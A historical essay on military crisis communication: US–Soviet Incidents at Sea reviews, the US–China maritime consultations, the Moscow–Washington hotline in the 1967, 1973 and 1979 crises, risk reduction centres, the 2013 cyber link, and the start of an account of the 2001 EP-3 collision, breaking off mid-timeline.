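The only remedy is a change in behaviour. Three weeks after the 1983 review, John Lehman, then Secretary of the Navy, said that when some kind of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped." He added that the Americans had changed their procedures after the Soviets objected to the way American pilots closed in on Soviet bombers flying out towards US exercises. Lehman had an interest in presenting the agreement as a success, but he is more believable because he volunteered that the US Navy had changed its own conduct.

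### USS Harlan County, April 1980

In the spring of 1980 the US Navy sent the USS Harlan County, a tank landing ship, to observe Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. These exercises were especially sensitive for Moscow because the Soviet Navy was then keeping its ballistic missile submarines near home, in waters its other forces could defend.

The United States claimed that Soviet ships and aircraft violated the agreement six times between 11 and 18 April, and Navy officials protested to the Soviet naval attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more incidents followed, on 20 and 26 April, so the protests apparently did not stop the harassment, at least not immediately. Winkler gives this account in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* but does not describe what the Soviet crews did or how the Soviet government replied, so the violations remain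 American allegations.

The yearly review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. The Pentagon's international security office had already considered postponing it, or moving it to a neutral city such as Vienna, because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan the previous December. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, was now considering a postponement too. On 29 April Vice Admiral S. R. Foley asked the Pentagon to approve a ninety-day delay if Hayward wanted one. A delay was understandably appealing, since American admirals were about to be the guests of a navy they believed had spent much of April harassing one of their ships.

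A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against the delay because the Soviets could claim that it breached the agreement and that the two sides had to renegotiate. The risk was serious because Moscow still wanted fixed minimum distances, and renegotiating would have reopened an argument that Washington had won in 1972. Cifrino also noted that the review existed to seek redress for violations, so the Americans would be giving up their remedy just when they needed it. The Pentagon did not approve the delay, and two weeks later the delegation was in Moscow to discuss the Harlan County and other incidents.

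The Americans showed their displeasure through the social programme instead. They declined the lavish entertainment outside the capital but kept a dinner given by the Soviet Navy's vice chief and a reception at the American ambassador's. The Soviet officers were offended and repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The argument was convenient for them, but the American delegation had come on much the same understanding.

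A year later, President Reagan's administration also had to decide whether to hold the annual meeting. Declassified memos in the Reagan Library's *Navy* folder on the Soviet Union show that the State Department had cut the 1980 meeting from ten days to five and dropped the usual goodwill tour. It favoured meeting again in 1981 under the same limits, noting that the two sides had met every year "without fail". Dennis Blair, a naval officer who had attended one of the sessions, told the National Security Council staff that the talks were the only standing channel between the two navies. He thought the Soviets valued them more than the Americans did, as "a membership badge in the superpower navy club". The White House agreed to the meeting, and the Soviet delegates visited the Smithsonian and a home and garden centre in Virginia instead of touring New York and Newport as the 1979 delegation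 had.

### The reviews in bad years

The first hard test had come much earlier, in October 1973, when Egypt and Syria went to war with Israel five months after Weinel and Alekseyev first met. The American and Soviet fleets gathered in the eastern Mediterranean in support of opposite sides, and Soviet warships trailed the American carriers. The complaint procedure was of little use in those weeks. The next review was not due until the following spring, and a protest through an attaché would have taken too long to help a captain who thought he might be under attack. Captains could rely only on the rules and on the special signals their navies had worked out in the agreement's first year.

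Winkler lists the war among the events that the agreement survived. The procedure did survive, since the yearly meetings continued, and Alekseyev greeted Weinel at the airport in Moscow in 1974. It is harder to say whether the rules helped keep the two fleets from fighting, because neither government wanted a naval war and their leaders exchanged messages throughout the crisis.

Better evidence comes from the autumn of 1983. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, west of Sakhalin Island, and the Soviet Navy then tried to interfere with the American and Japanese ships searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure. Foley, who had suggested the delay in 1980 and by then commanded the Pacific Fleet, summed up the American message as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out," and recalled that the Soviets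 did. At the 1984 review, Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth found the Soviet delegates unusually open about their conduct. These are American recollections, and nobody has published the Soviet orders that might confirm them. But relations that autumn were about as bad as they had been in twenty years, so better relations cannot explain why the interference stopped.

The killing of Major Nicholson delayed the 1985 review until November. To protest the killing, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told Moscow that the meeting in Washington would include no social events, which provoked the Soviets to withdraw. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*, he acted over the Navy's objections and without consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

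The Soviets had put up with a reduced programme since 1980, so they could evidently do without the tours. In 1985 they apparently objected to losing all hospitality, which would have mattered to officers who saw the meetings as proof that the US Navy regarded them as equals. The episode also showed that the US Navy, which ran the channel, could not stop its civilian chief from disrupting it.

The reporting and review procedure did not apply when Soviet frigates bumped the American warships Caron and Yorktown in 1988. The 1972 agreement covers only waters outside the territorial sea, and the American ships were inside it, asserting innocent passage, the right to cross such waters without threatening anyone. According to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018), the frigate Bezzavetny ran along the Yorktown's port side to force it out of Soviet waters. Because the bumping was deliberate, a Soviet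 admiral could hardly have apologised for it as a mistake at the next annual review.

Two years earlier, after both American ships made a similar passage, Moscow had treated the same dispute as a diplomatic matter. According to Wikipedia's *1986 Black Sea incident*, the Soviet foreign ministry summoned the American chargé d'affaires and held two press conferences. Admiral Vladimir Chernavin, the head of the Soviet Navy, said that foreign warships could use innocent passage only in areas that the Soviet government had announced, and that the Black Sea had none. Naval officers could not resolve this disagreement by reviewing photographs of a collision, and it was settled only when the two governments reached an agreement in 1989.

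### Reviews without results, then no reviews

The delegations kept meeting after Russia annexed Crimea. They met in June 2016, two months after Russian jets had passed an estimated 30 feet from the USS Donald Cook. Admiral Richardson said the Americans used the meeting "to communicate that that type of behavior is just not helpful", as Copp reported for Stars and Stripes. Copp places the meeting in Naples, but U.S. European Command says the Russian Navy hosted it in Moscow on 8 June. Moscow is more likely, because the hosts alternate and the Americans hosted the next meeting.

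Nine days later American and Russian warships had a close encounter in the Mediterranean, and this time each side complained in public. The Russian defence ministry said that an American destroyer had come dangerously near a Russian warship and flagrantly broken the collision rules (MarineLink, 2016). An anonymous American official said the Russian ship had behaved in an "unsafe and unprofessional" way near two American ones. A Russian admiral who privately thought his captain was at fault would have found it awkward to say so in 2017, because his ministry had already publicly blamed the American ship.

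The American and Russian navies met at Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017. That November, the U.S. Naval Institute reported, a Russian Su-30 fighter came within 50 feet of an American P-8 patrol aircraft over the Black Sea. Some accounts put the distance at five feet. Lehman had described a process in which one side raised a practice and the other gave it up, but that process had stopped working for close passes by aircraft. Winkler called the 2016 passes "rare hiccups" in a 44-year record. They may have been rare, but the Americans had complained about this behaviour face to face, and it continued. If Moscow was using the passes to object to American forces near its coast, better evidence would not have persuaded it to stop.

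The navies held further reviews in Moscow in July 2018 and in Washington in July 2019. They skipped 2020 because of the pandemic and met again in Moscow on 25 May 2021, 22 months after the Washington review. Encounters continued between those two meetings. In November 2020 Russia's defence ministry said it had caught the destroyer USS John McCain in disputed waters in the Sea of Japan.

Accounts differ on how regular the reviews had been before then. In the article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Moss mentions breaks of several years but doesn't date them. If the State Department's memo is right, they cannot have come before 1981. A caption to one of Winkler's articles calls the 2012 meeting the fortieth annual review, which would be correct if the navies had met every year since 1973, but this may be a mix-up with the fortieth anniversary of the signing.

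The last publicly known review took place in May 2021. The United States and Russia stopped high-level military contact that autumn, and Winkler expected no celebration of the agreement's fiftieth anniversary in May 2022. But the US Navy was still applying the agreement and recording breaches at least until the spring of 2022. Merz's order about underreporting, issued on 8 March 2022, twelve days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, told commands to collect reports of violations for the next annual consultations. Neither government is known to have withdrawn since, so the rules still appear to be in force, but the two sides are not known to have met to discuss them for more than five years.

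The military dialogue that the two governments restored in February 2026 does not fill this gap. They agreed to it at talks in Abu Dhabi attended by General Alexus Grynkewich, the head of U.S. European Command, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026). It lets senior officials reach each other quickly and warn of coming military movements, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The U.S. Navy's 2021 instruction on the 1972 agreement has separate procedures for communication through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Generals could therefore talk every week without the navies ever reviewing the logs of a near miss. If the reviews resume, the first delegations will face a backlog of several years, including encounters that took place while Russia was at war with Ukraine and the United States was arming Ukraine.

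### The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement

Washington and Moscow agreed on rules and then met to review how their crews had followed them. The United States and China started with the meetings, which the MMCA created in 1998, and had no bilateral rules of behavior until 2014. Until then, an American officer who complained about a Chinese pilot could appeal to international law or good airmanship, but not to rules the two militaries had agreed on.

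This made it easier for the talks to shift from how a pilot had flown to whether the American aircraft should have been there at all. The 2014 rules did not end that argument. After the annual session in Hawaii in November 2025, the Chinese navy's statement criticised American freedom-of-navigation operations, which US forces often carry out in the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, according to gCaptain. These voyages are meant to challenge what Washington sees as excessive claims to control the sea.

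A delegation of officers can take home a complaint about conduct and see that pilots keep further away, but it has no authority to end American patrols or to accept them on China's behalf. In Beijing's view, a Chinese officer who discussed only how far away pilots should keep would be treating the patrols as normal.

The meetings are also easy to stop. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the two militaries did not meet between December 2021 and April 2024 because Beijing had suspended the meetings over the Pelosi visit. During this gap, in the autumn of 2023, the Pentagon accused Chinese pilots of making many risky approaches to American and allied surveillance aircraft. The Americans thus had an unusually long list of complaints and no meeting at which to present it. From April 2024 to November 2026, the two militaries met each spring and each November, even through months of tension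 over trade.

Officers from U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the Pacific Fleet, Pacific Air Forces and the Coast Guard met representatives of the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, at the working group in Honolulu on 28 and 29 May 2026, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2026). China's coast guard belongs to a separate police force, so the Chinese officers at the meeting did not command many of the vessels that cause incidents.

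The second working group of the year and the annual session took place in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2026) quoted the Chinese navy as saying that the delegates had "candid, practical and constructive discussions" on safety at sea and in the air. They reviewed the 2014 rules and discussed ways to improve safety. Xinhua says that they agreed on an agenda for the 2027 working groups, while China Military Online says only that they exchanged ideas about topics. In Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a Chinese military expert said that regular dialogue could reduce miscalculation. None of these reports mentions a particular encounter, a complaint or a promise to change anything.

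### Private or public, officers or diplomats

Complaining in private makes it easier for the other side to give way, because nobody has to explain a retreat at home. But neither outsiders nor the crews who made the complaint can tell whether it had any effect. Publishing a video puts pressure on a government that has ignored quieter complaints and warns allies what to expect, but it also commits both sides to a version of events. It therefore makes sense to go to the attaché first and publish video only if the practice continues after a review, though in June 2016 neither side waited that long.

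Naval officers can usually deal with complaints about seamanship by themselves, and Blair found the talks with the Soviets short, businesslike and free of ideology. But a legal dispute raised at a naval review will probably take up the whole meeting, and a near miss can become a question of national dignity when diplomats handle it. Naval reviews and diplomatic talks work best in parallel, as they did between 1988 and 1989, when Washington and Moscow discussed the legal dispute in a separate forum.

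Fixed dates make a review harder to postpone, as the Harlan County affair shows. The review was already on the calendar, so neither government had to ask for a meeting, and the officials who wanted to postpone it had to win the argument. If the Americans had needed to request a special session in April 1980, the same officials could have blocked it by doing nothing. A special meeting under the MMCA needs the consent of both sides, and after a serious incident the angrier side may refuse.

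A government can also cancel a regular meeting over a matter unrelated to how pilots fly, as happened with the MMCA. Even when meetings go ahead, complaints may wait months to be reviewed. The Harlan County incidents happened to fall just before a review, but a complaint about a ship harassed in June would have waited eleven months for the next one. The attaché matters because he can receive complaints at any time of year, and governments usually keep their embassies open when they cancel talks.

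### When a review has become empty

Two governments can keep meeting on schedule long after the meetings have stopped affecting what happens at sea. The length of the meetings is a poor guide to whether they still have an effect. The reviews of 2018, 2019 and 2021 each lasted a day, compared with ten days in the 1970s, but much of the earlier time was spent on tours and dinners.

A more telling warning sign is that neither side ever changes a procedure. Lehman could name a change that each navy had made, but nobody has described anything similar from the US–Russian meetings after 2014. Any changes may have been kept secret, but the close passes were public, and they continued. A shortage of reports from crews is another warning sign, because officers have little reason to report a violation if they expect nothing to come of it. However, confusion between the US Navy's two sets of criteria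 could explain the gaps that Merz complained about just as well.

Outsiders have to judge the MMCA mostly by the wording of official statements. In November 2025 the Chinese navy said that the two sides had "reviewed typical cases of encounters at sea and in the air", according to CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster. A year later its statement on the Shanghai session mentioned the yearly review of the rules but not the cases. The published accounts of the 2026 statement also contain no criticism of American freedom-of-navigation operations. The delegates may still have discussed individual encounters, but in a friendlier mood that made public criticism unnecessary. Or they may have kept the meeting pleasant by avoiding discussion of incidents, even though that is the meeting's purpose. The behaviour of Chinese and American pilots over the next year will be better evidence than either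 statement.

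## Building and staffing a direct line

A yearly review or a protest through an attaché is too slow for a government that needs an explanation the same night. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow found out how slow their other channels were. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President Kennedy a long letter suggesting terms. The American embassy in Moscow had to translate it, encode it and send it in sections, and Washington waited about twelve hours for the whole text. Khrushchev then had his next two messages read out on Radio Moscow, which was quicker but made his offers public. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled in his memoirs that a telegraph messenger collected his coded cables by bicycle.

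The idea of a direct line predated the Cuban missile crisis. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces it to 1958, when Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, suggested it to American officials. Washington formally proposed a link in April 1962 and Moscow submitted a draft treaty in June, but talks stalled until the crisis convinced both governments that they needed one. They signed the agreement in June 1963 and opened the line on 30 August.

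### How the line works

The early proposals were for a telephone. The negotiators chose a teletype, a machine that prints at one end what an operator types at the other, because they feared that a conversation could make a crisis worse. A leader on the telephone might lose his temper, decide too quickly or be mistranslated. A printed message gives him time to consult, and both governments have the same text.

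Each side writes in its own language and the receiving side translates, so the recipient can check a doubtful phrase against the original, as the Americans did at the worst moment of the June 1967 crisis. But translation takes time. On 8 June, American operators received a Soviet message at 10:15 a.m. President Johnson had a quick translation at 10:31, but the official one was not ready until 12:35 p.m.

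The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, and a radio circuit through Tangier carried service messages, according to Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace-research site. Operators were to switch to the radio circuit if the cable failed, according to FAS's *Hotline*. Each government supplied the other, through its embassy, with the code tapes needed to decrypt its messages, and neither had to reveal anything about the ciphers it used for its own secrets.

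Operators test the line every hour, with the Americans sending on even hours and the Russians on odd ones. They have traditionally sent passages from literature and other texts that nobody could mistake for a political message. Military translators staff the American terminal in the Pentagon around the clock, and the tests keep them in practice. The tests also mean that if a leader's message goes unanswered after a successful test, the sender can be fairly sure the equipment has not failed.

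For its first four years, the Washington-Moscow hotline carried only tests and New Year greetings, according to The Liberty Incident, a website about an attack on an American ship during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. When the first real message arrived, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara discovered that the line ended at the Pentagon. He had it extended to the White House, a stretch the tests had not covered.

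Under a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union added two satellite circuits and more terminals in each country, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The original circuits had to stay in service until the satellites worked and both sides agreed to retire them, according to FAS's *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America*, although Simon and Simon write that a satellite circuit replaced the cables. One wire circuit was still in use after the 1984 upgrade, which added fax machines. These were much faster than the teletype and could send maps and charts, as Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) notes. Maps are useful when the dispute is over where a ship or an army is. The line now uses email.

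### The first messages of June 1967

Israel attacked Egypt on the morning of 5 June 1967, and Jordan and Syria were soon fighting too. Moscow armed Egypt and Syria, and Washington had close ties to Israel, so each feared that the other would step in. Over six days, President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, exchanged 20 messages over the hotline, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Simon and Simon count 19, plus one American telegram that operators re-sent over it. The two leaders had not used the hotline during the three weeks of rising tension before the war, when they wrote to each other through their embassies. All times below are Washington time.

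On the first morning, Secretary of State Dean Rusk sent Washington's first appeal by ordinary cable to the American embassy in Moscow, for delivery to the Soviet foreign minister. Kosygin's hotline message arrived at 7:59 a.m. He wanted the fighting to end and asked Johnson to use his influence with Israel. According to *Memorandum of Conversation*, Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson later told Davis that the Soviet operators had also asked more than once when Johnson would be at the machine. Johnson's answer left at 8:57 and reached Moscow two minutes later, according to a note on *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* (Johnson, 1967).

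Thompson recalled that Johnson's answer was addressed to "Comrade Kosygin" because the American operators had asked their Soviet counterparts for the correct form. Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end, said the Russians wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them. The file copy reads "Chairman Kosygin", so Thompson may have been wrong about the message, or the operators may have changed the heading. In either case, the two sides had not settled the forms of address during four years of hourly tests.

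These first messages did little more than show each leader that the other at least claimed to want peace. Simon and Simon suspect that the Soviet leadership drafted Kosygin's message before the war to buy time for its Arab allies. They point out that it lacked urgency and mentioned only Israel and Egypt, although Jordan and Syria had joined the war hours earlier, but they concede that the Soviet leaders may not have known what was happening on the other fronts. Their case also relies heavily on a book by Isabella Ginor and Gideon Remez, who believe the Soviet Union engineered the war.

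The messages of 6 June had more effect. Cairo had accused American carrier aircraft of joining the attack on Egypt, and the Soviet press was repeating similar charges. American diplomats had complained about the coverage with little result. At 10:21 a.m. Johnson denied the story in *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin* and told Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are". Soviet ships had been following the carriers since 2 June, so Kosygin could check the denial. Moscow asked the ships whether American planes had taken part. They reported that none had, and the charge disappeared from the Soviet media. But Kosygin never told Johnson what he had found out, so American diplomats went on denying the charge for days.

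The same message showed that the hotline could work faster than the governments at either end. It could deliver a message in minutes, but Soviet diplomats needed most of a day to turn this one into a negotiating position. Johnson asked Moscow to support a United Nations resolution for a cease-fire and a withdrawal of forces. Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply, and by then the Soviet ambassador at the UN, Nikolai Fedorenko, had accepted a cease-fire with no withdrawal. Thompson said that Washington would probably have agreed to include withdrawal. Officials in the Situation Room, the White House crisis centre, wondered whether Fedorenko would be in trouble, but Simon and Simon find that Moscow had authorised the simpler text as a fallback. Moscow's instructions travelled so slowly that a deputy foreign minister had to telephone New York on an open line to say new ones were coming.

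### A message that calmed

On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. The US Sixth Fleet ordered eight armed planes to defend it. A Soviet observer could have taken American carrier planes flying towards Egypt as proof of Cairo's accusation.

Jewish Virtual Library's *State Department Documents from the 1967 War* shows that the Americans warned Moscow by two routes. At 10:15 a.m. Foy Kohler of the State Department telephoned the Soviet chargé d'affaires, Yuri Chernyakov, and said the planes were coming only to investigate. He called again at 11:00 to say that Israel had carried out the attack. Johnson's hotline message left at 11:17 and reached Moscow at 11:24. Kosygin learned of the attack from that message, according to Simon and Simon, although his embassy had known for more than an hour.

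Kosygin answered at 12:20 p.m. that he had immediately passed the message to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. This mattered because Egyptian forces were the most likely to fire on the planes, and Washington could no longer easily reach Nasser directly. Kosygin had thought "Liberty" was a type of ship, and Kohler corrected this in another call to Chernyakov. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, told the president that this kind of exchange was one reason the link existed. Thompson thought the exchange "made a big impression on the Russians".

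The message was not entirely accurate. Johnson wrote that investigation was the planes' "sole purpose", but at 9:39 a.m. the fleet's commander had authorised the pilots to destroy the attackers if necessary to protect the ship. The commander had also recalled the strike aircraft at 10:40, before the hotline message left Washington. Johnson may not have known either fact. If a pilot had sunk a torpedo boat that morning, Kosygin would have had good reason to doubt whatever Johnson told him next.

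### A message that alarmed

By 10 June Israel was advancing into Syria, although it had accepted a cease-fire. Johnson and Kosygin exchanged six messages in just over three hours. The times come from the same documents and the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*.

| Sent | From | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 8:48 a.m. | Kosygin | If Israel did not stop within hours, Moscow would act alone, including by military means |
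| 9:39 | Johnson | Israel had promised a real cease-fire and believed the firing had stopped; Washington had no way to reach Syria |
| 9:44 | Kosygin | The American information was wrong, and Israel was advancing on Damascus |
| 10:58 | Johnson | Israel denied any advance on Damascus; had Moscow pressed Syria to stop firing? |
| 11:31 | Kosygin | Moscow had just been in touch with Damascus |
| 11:58 | Johnson | A friendlier closing message |

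Thompson checked that the Russian text actually contained the word "military." Richard Helms, the CIA director, said the voices in the first couple of hours were the lowest he had ever heard in such a meeting, according to Saunders in *Memorandum for the Record*. Some of those present worried that too polite a reply would look like backing down.

Johnson sent a calm written reply, but he also ordered the Sixth Fleet to turn towards the eastern Mediterranean after Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the change of course to Moscow. Simon and Simon write that the Americans made no counter-threats, which is true of the hotline messages, but Johnson conveyed a threat by moving the fleet. Because he left it out of the hotline messages, Kosygin could back away without answering it.

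Johnson's assurance that the firing had stopped reached Kosygin within minutes, but Kosygin did not believe it because his own sources in Damascus contradicted it. Most officials in the Situation Room also thought the Israelis were probably still advancing. At about 10 a.m. Nicholas Katzenbach, the under secretary of state, told the Israeli ambassador that Washington had passed Israel's assurance to Moscow and that American credibility would suffer if it was untrue. Tension eased once Israel had told the UN, in televised proceedings, that it would accept the UN observers' cease-fire arrangements, and the fighting died down.

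Kosygin's threat probably added to the American pressure on Israel, since Katzenbach left the meeting to see the Israeli ambassador. But it was not the only source, because Rusk had already sent Israel an urgent appeal the night before.

### October 1973 and December 1979

Egypt and Syria fought Israel again in October 1973, while the American and Soviet fleets watched each other in the Mediterranean. Washington and Moscow used the hotline in that war too, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963). On 23 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used it to protest at Israeli breaches of a cease-fire. He sent his most dangerous message through Dobrynin, who telephoned Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, on the night of 24 October and read out a letter. In it, Brezhnev warned that he might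 act alone if Washington would not join him in sending troops. American officials raised the alert level of their forces around the world and replied through Dobrynin. The warning was much like Kosygin's in 1967 and caused at least as much alarm, although it did not come over the hotline.

Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. On 27 December the Soviet government told the American ambassador in Moscow, Thomas Watson, that the Afghan government had asked for help. President Carter used the hotline the next day to say he could in no way accept this explanation, and called the invasion "a clear threat to the peace", according to the text published by Alpha History. He had reason to disbelieve the explanation, since Soviet forces had killed the Afghan president, Hafizullah Amin, on the day Watson received it.

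The Soviet leadership approved Brezhnev's reply to Carter on 29 December (Wilson Center, *Excerpt from the Minutes of the CC CPSU Politburo Meeting*, 1979). It repeated the claim that Afghanistan had asked for the troops, and it objected to the "immoderate tone" of Carter's message. UPI (1979) reported the same day that Carter had used the hotline to tell Brezhnev to withdraw or face "very serious consequences". Once the warning was public, any Soviet withdrawal would have looked like giving in to it.

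Carter began all six of his hotline exchanges with Brezhnev. Simon and Simon, in *Emotion norm violations in small communities*, argue that each exchange broke at least one unwritten rule, such as keeping messages private or looking for a joint solution. They think these repeated breaches eroded the trust that had made the hotline useful. They treat the two leaders as an "emotional community", which is a lot of theory to apply to ten or twelve messages, and the 1963 agreement states only that the link is for emergencies. But there is a real difference from 1967, when Johnson's message about the Liberty gave Kosygin new information he could use. Carter's message gave Brezhnev a predictable opinion about a decision Brezhnev had already carried out.

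### Accidents, false alarms and duty officers

On 30 September 1971, the two governments agreed to add satellites to the hotline and also signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. The 1963 agreement had set up the hotline but did not require them to use it. The 1971 accidents agreement requires each to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. They must also report unidentified objects picked up by their missile-warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems or their communications. These duties apply only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war. Urgent notices go mainly by the hotline.

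Under the agreement, a government does not have to know who or what caused an event before reporting it. This is the agreement's most original part, because officials' first instinct is usually to wait for an explanation. However, each government decides for itself whether an event is dangerous enough to report. On 9 November 1979 a training program made screens at the American air-defence headquarters show a mass Soviet missile attack. Officers ruled out a real attack within minutes, so American officials could argue that there was nothing to report. Brezhnev learned of the false alarm from the press and wrote to Carter to complain.

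The agreement also required notice of missile tests aimed beyond a country's own territory in the other's direction. Such notices are too routine for a president to handle, so Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner pressed for permanent offices to deal with routine messages. Warner had negotiated the 1972 agreement as a Navy official. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and one in the Soviet defence ministry, which opened the following year. Duty officers work there day and night, exchanging notices of missile launches under the 1971 and 1972 agreements. Later treaties added many more notices and inspection messages. Most messages use fixed formats, so translators have little to misread and nobody has to guess at the sender's tone.

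The centres can keep working when the leaders are not talking. In November 2024, the same month the Kremlin said the leaders' hotline was not in use, Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Kremlin said its centre had sent Washington an automatic warning 30 minutes beforehand, and the Pentagon confirmed it had received notice shortly before the launch. The warning made American officers less likely to mistake the launch for an attack on the United States or its allies.

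### The cyber link

In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin agreed to extend these arrangements to attacks on computer networks through three channels. Technical teams would exchange information about malicious software that appeared to come from the other country's territory. The risk reduction centres would take urgent questions about serious incidents at any hour. In a crisis, a secure voice line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council.

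The division made sense because network attacks are hard to attribute. An attacker in a third country can work through Russian computers, and a criminal attack can look like espionage. A government that sees a power company under attack from a Russian address can ask Moscow whether it knows about the traffic and can stop it, without first accusing Moscow of sending it.

The best-known use of the link came on 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, when the Obama administration sent a message through the risk reduction centres about hacking aimed at American election systems. The Washington Post reported in June 2017 that the message described malicious activity from servers in Russia and warned that interference would be unacceptable. Russia confirmed receipt the next day but replied only after the election, when it denied the accusation.

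By then Washington had already warned Moscow by other routes. Obama had confronted Putin in China in September, and on 7 October US intelligence agencies publicly blamed the Russian government for hacking American political organisations. The national security adviser, Susan Rice, gave the Russian ambassador a message for Putin the same day. Some of Obama's officials believed that the warnings together had kept Russia from sabotaging the voting itself. Nobody has shown that Russia planned to, and the later October message followed several other warnings, so its own effect can't be isolated.

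The link delivered the message and returned an acknowledgment within a day, which many channels have failed to do. But Washington was writing to the government it held responsible, and could expect a denial whether or not the charge was true. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the link would handle an attack that puzzled both sides, which is the situation it was designed for. It would have been a better test if Washington had found something odd early and sent the technical details as a question.

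### Text or voice, leaders or duty officers

The 1967 record mostly supports the choice of text over voice. On 10 June Johnson had 25 minutes between reading Kosygin's threat and approving a reply, and he used them to consult people who knew the Russian language and the Soviet leadership. On the telephone he would have had to respond at once. But as Simon and Simon point out, writing is clumsy for bargaining, and Fedorenko and his American counterpart settled the cease-fire terms in person. Voice is probably more useful between lower-level officials who need to ask each other technical questions and whose words do not commit their governments.

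A message from a leader gets more attention than other messages. Johnson's complaint about the carrier story led Moscow to check it, after his diplomats' complaints had achieved little. But leaders cannot examine every strange radar trace, and a message between presidents makes an event look grave. Duty officers can report something small or half-understood without making it look grave. They can decide little themselves, so their centre needs a fast route to someone with the authority to decide, and its staff should test that route as often as they test the cable.

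There is also a case for reserving a leaders' line for emergencies. After the 1967 war, Kosygin rejected Johnson's suggestion of yearly summits and said Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk. Simon and Simon worry that such casual use would weaken the signal a hotline message sends. Routine traffic, however, keeps staff competent and makes contact seem normal. Washington and Moscow ended up with a channel for each purpose, sending launch notices and inspection paperwork through the centres and leaving the hotline for leaders.

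China is largely outside this system. It agreed with Russia in 2009 to give notice of ballistic missile launches, but has no comparable standing agreement with the United States. On 19 November 2026 the three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention hotlines, launch notices or any other crisis link. It also does not lay out steps for managing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The last formal US–Chinese talks on nuclear arms control took place in November 2023, and Beijing declined to continue them because of American arms transfers to Taiwan.

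## Reaching someone after the 2001 EP-3 collision

On the morning of Sunday 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The fighter's pilot died, and China held the plane's 24 crew members for eleven days. Ordinary phone calls from the American embassy to the Chinese foreign ministry, and from senior officials in Washington to their counterparts, went unanswered. The two defence ministries had no hotline in 2001 and did not agree on the Defense Telephone Link until 2008, although many retellings describe a military hotline ringing unanswered in Beijing.

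The silence was also shorter than in those retellings. China's foreign ministry summoned the American ambassador about twelve hours after the collision. The two sides then met almost daily and spent most of the remaining ten days arguing over who was to blame and what the United States would say about it.

### The first day

The American plane was a Navy EP-3, a slow propeller aircraft that collects radio and radar signals. Two Chinese F-8 fighters intercepted it about 104 kilometres from Hainan island, well outside China's territorial airspace but above its exclusive economic zone. One of the fighter pilots, Wang Wei, made three close passes. On the third, his jet hit the EP-3's left outer propeller and then its nose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001).

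China has always said that the EP-3 veered into the fighter. Wang's wingman said the two jets were flying parallel to it, about 400 metres away. The American version is much more plausible, because a fighter at that distance could easily have avoided a propeller plane, and American crews had already photographed Wang flying within ten feet of them.

The EP-3 fell thousands of feet before its pilot, Lieutenant Shane Osborn, regained control. The crew sent distress calls, heard no reply, and landed at Lingshui, Wang's base. Osborn told The Wire China (2026) that the second Chinese pilot had asked his controllers for permission to shoot the EP-3 down and that they had refused. Osborn did not explain how he knew, though linguists aboard the EP-3 might have overheard the exchange.

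The Chinese account comes mainly from *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (Tang, 2009), a memoir by the foreign minister of the time. Tang is openly partisan but careful about dates and hours. The table combines his memoir with the sources above, a State Department oral history in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), and a Newsweek report republished by Digital Journal as *White House Called Friends Of Bush Sr. For Advice*. Washington was 13 hours behind Beijing until American clocks went forward that night, and 12 hours behind afterwards.

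| Beijing | Washington | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 9:07 a.m. | Saturday 8:07 p.m. | The aircraft collide |
| 9:33 a.m. | 8:33 p.m. | The EP-3 lands at Lingshui |
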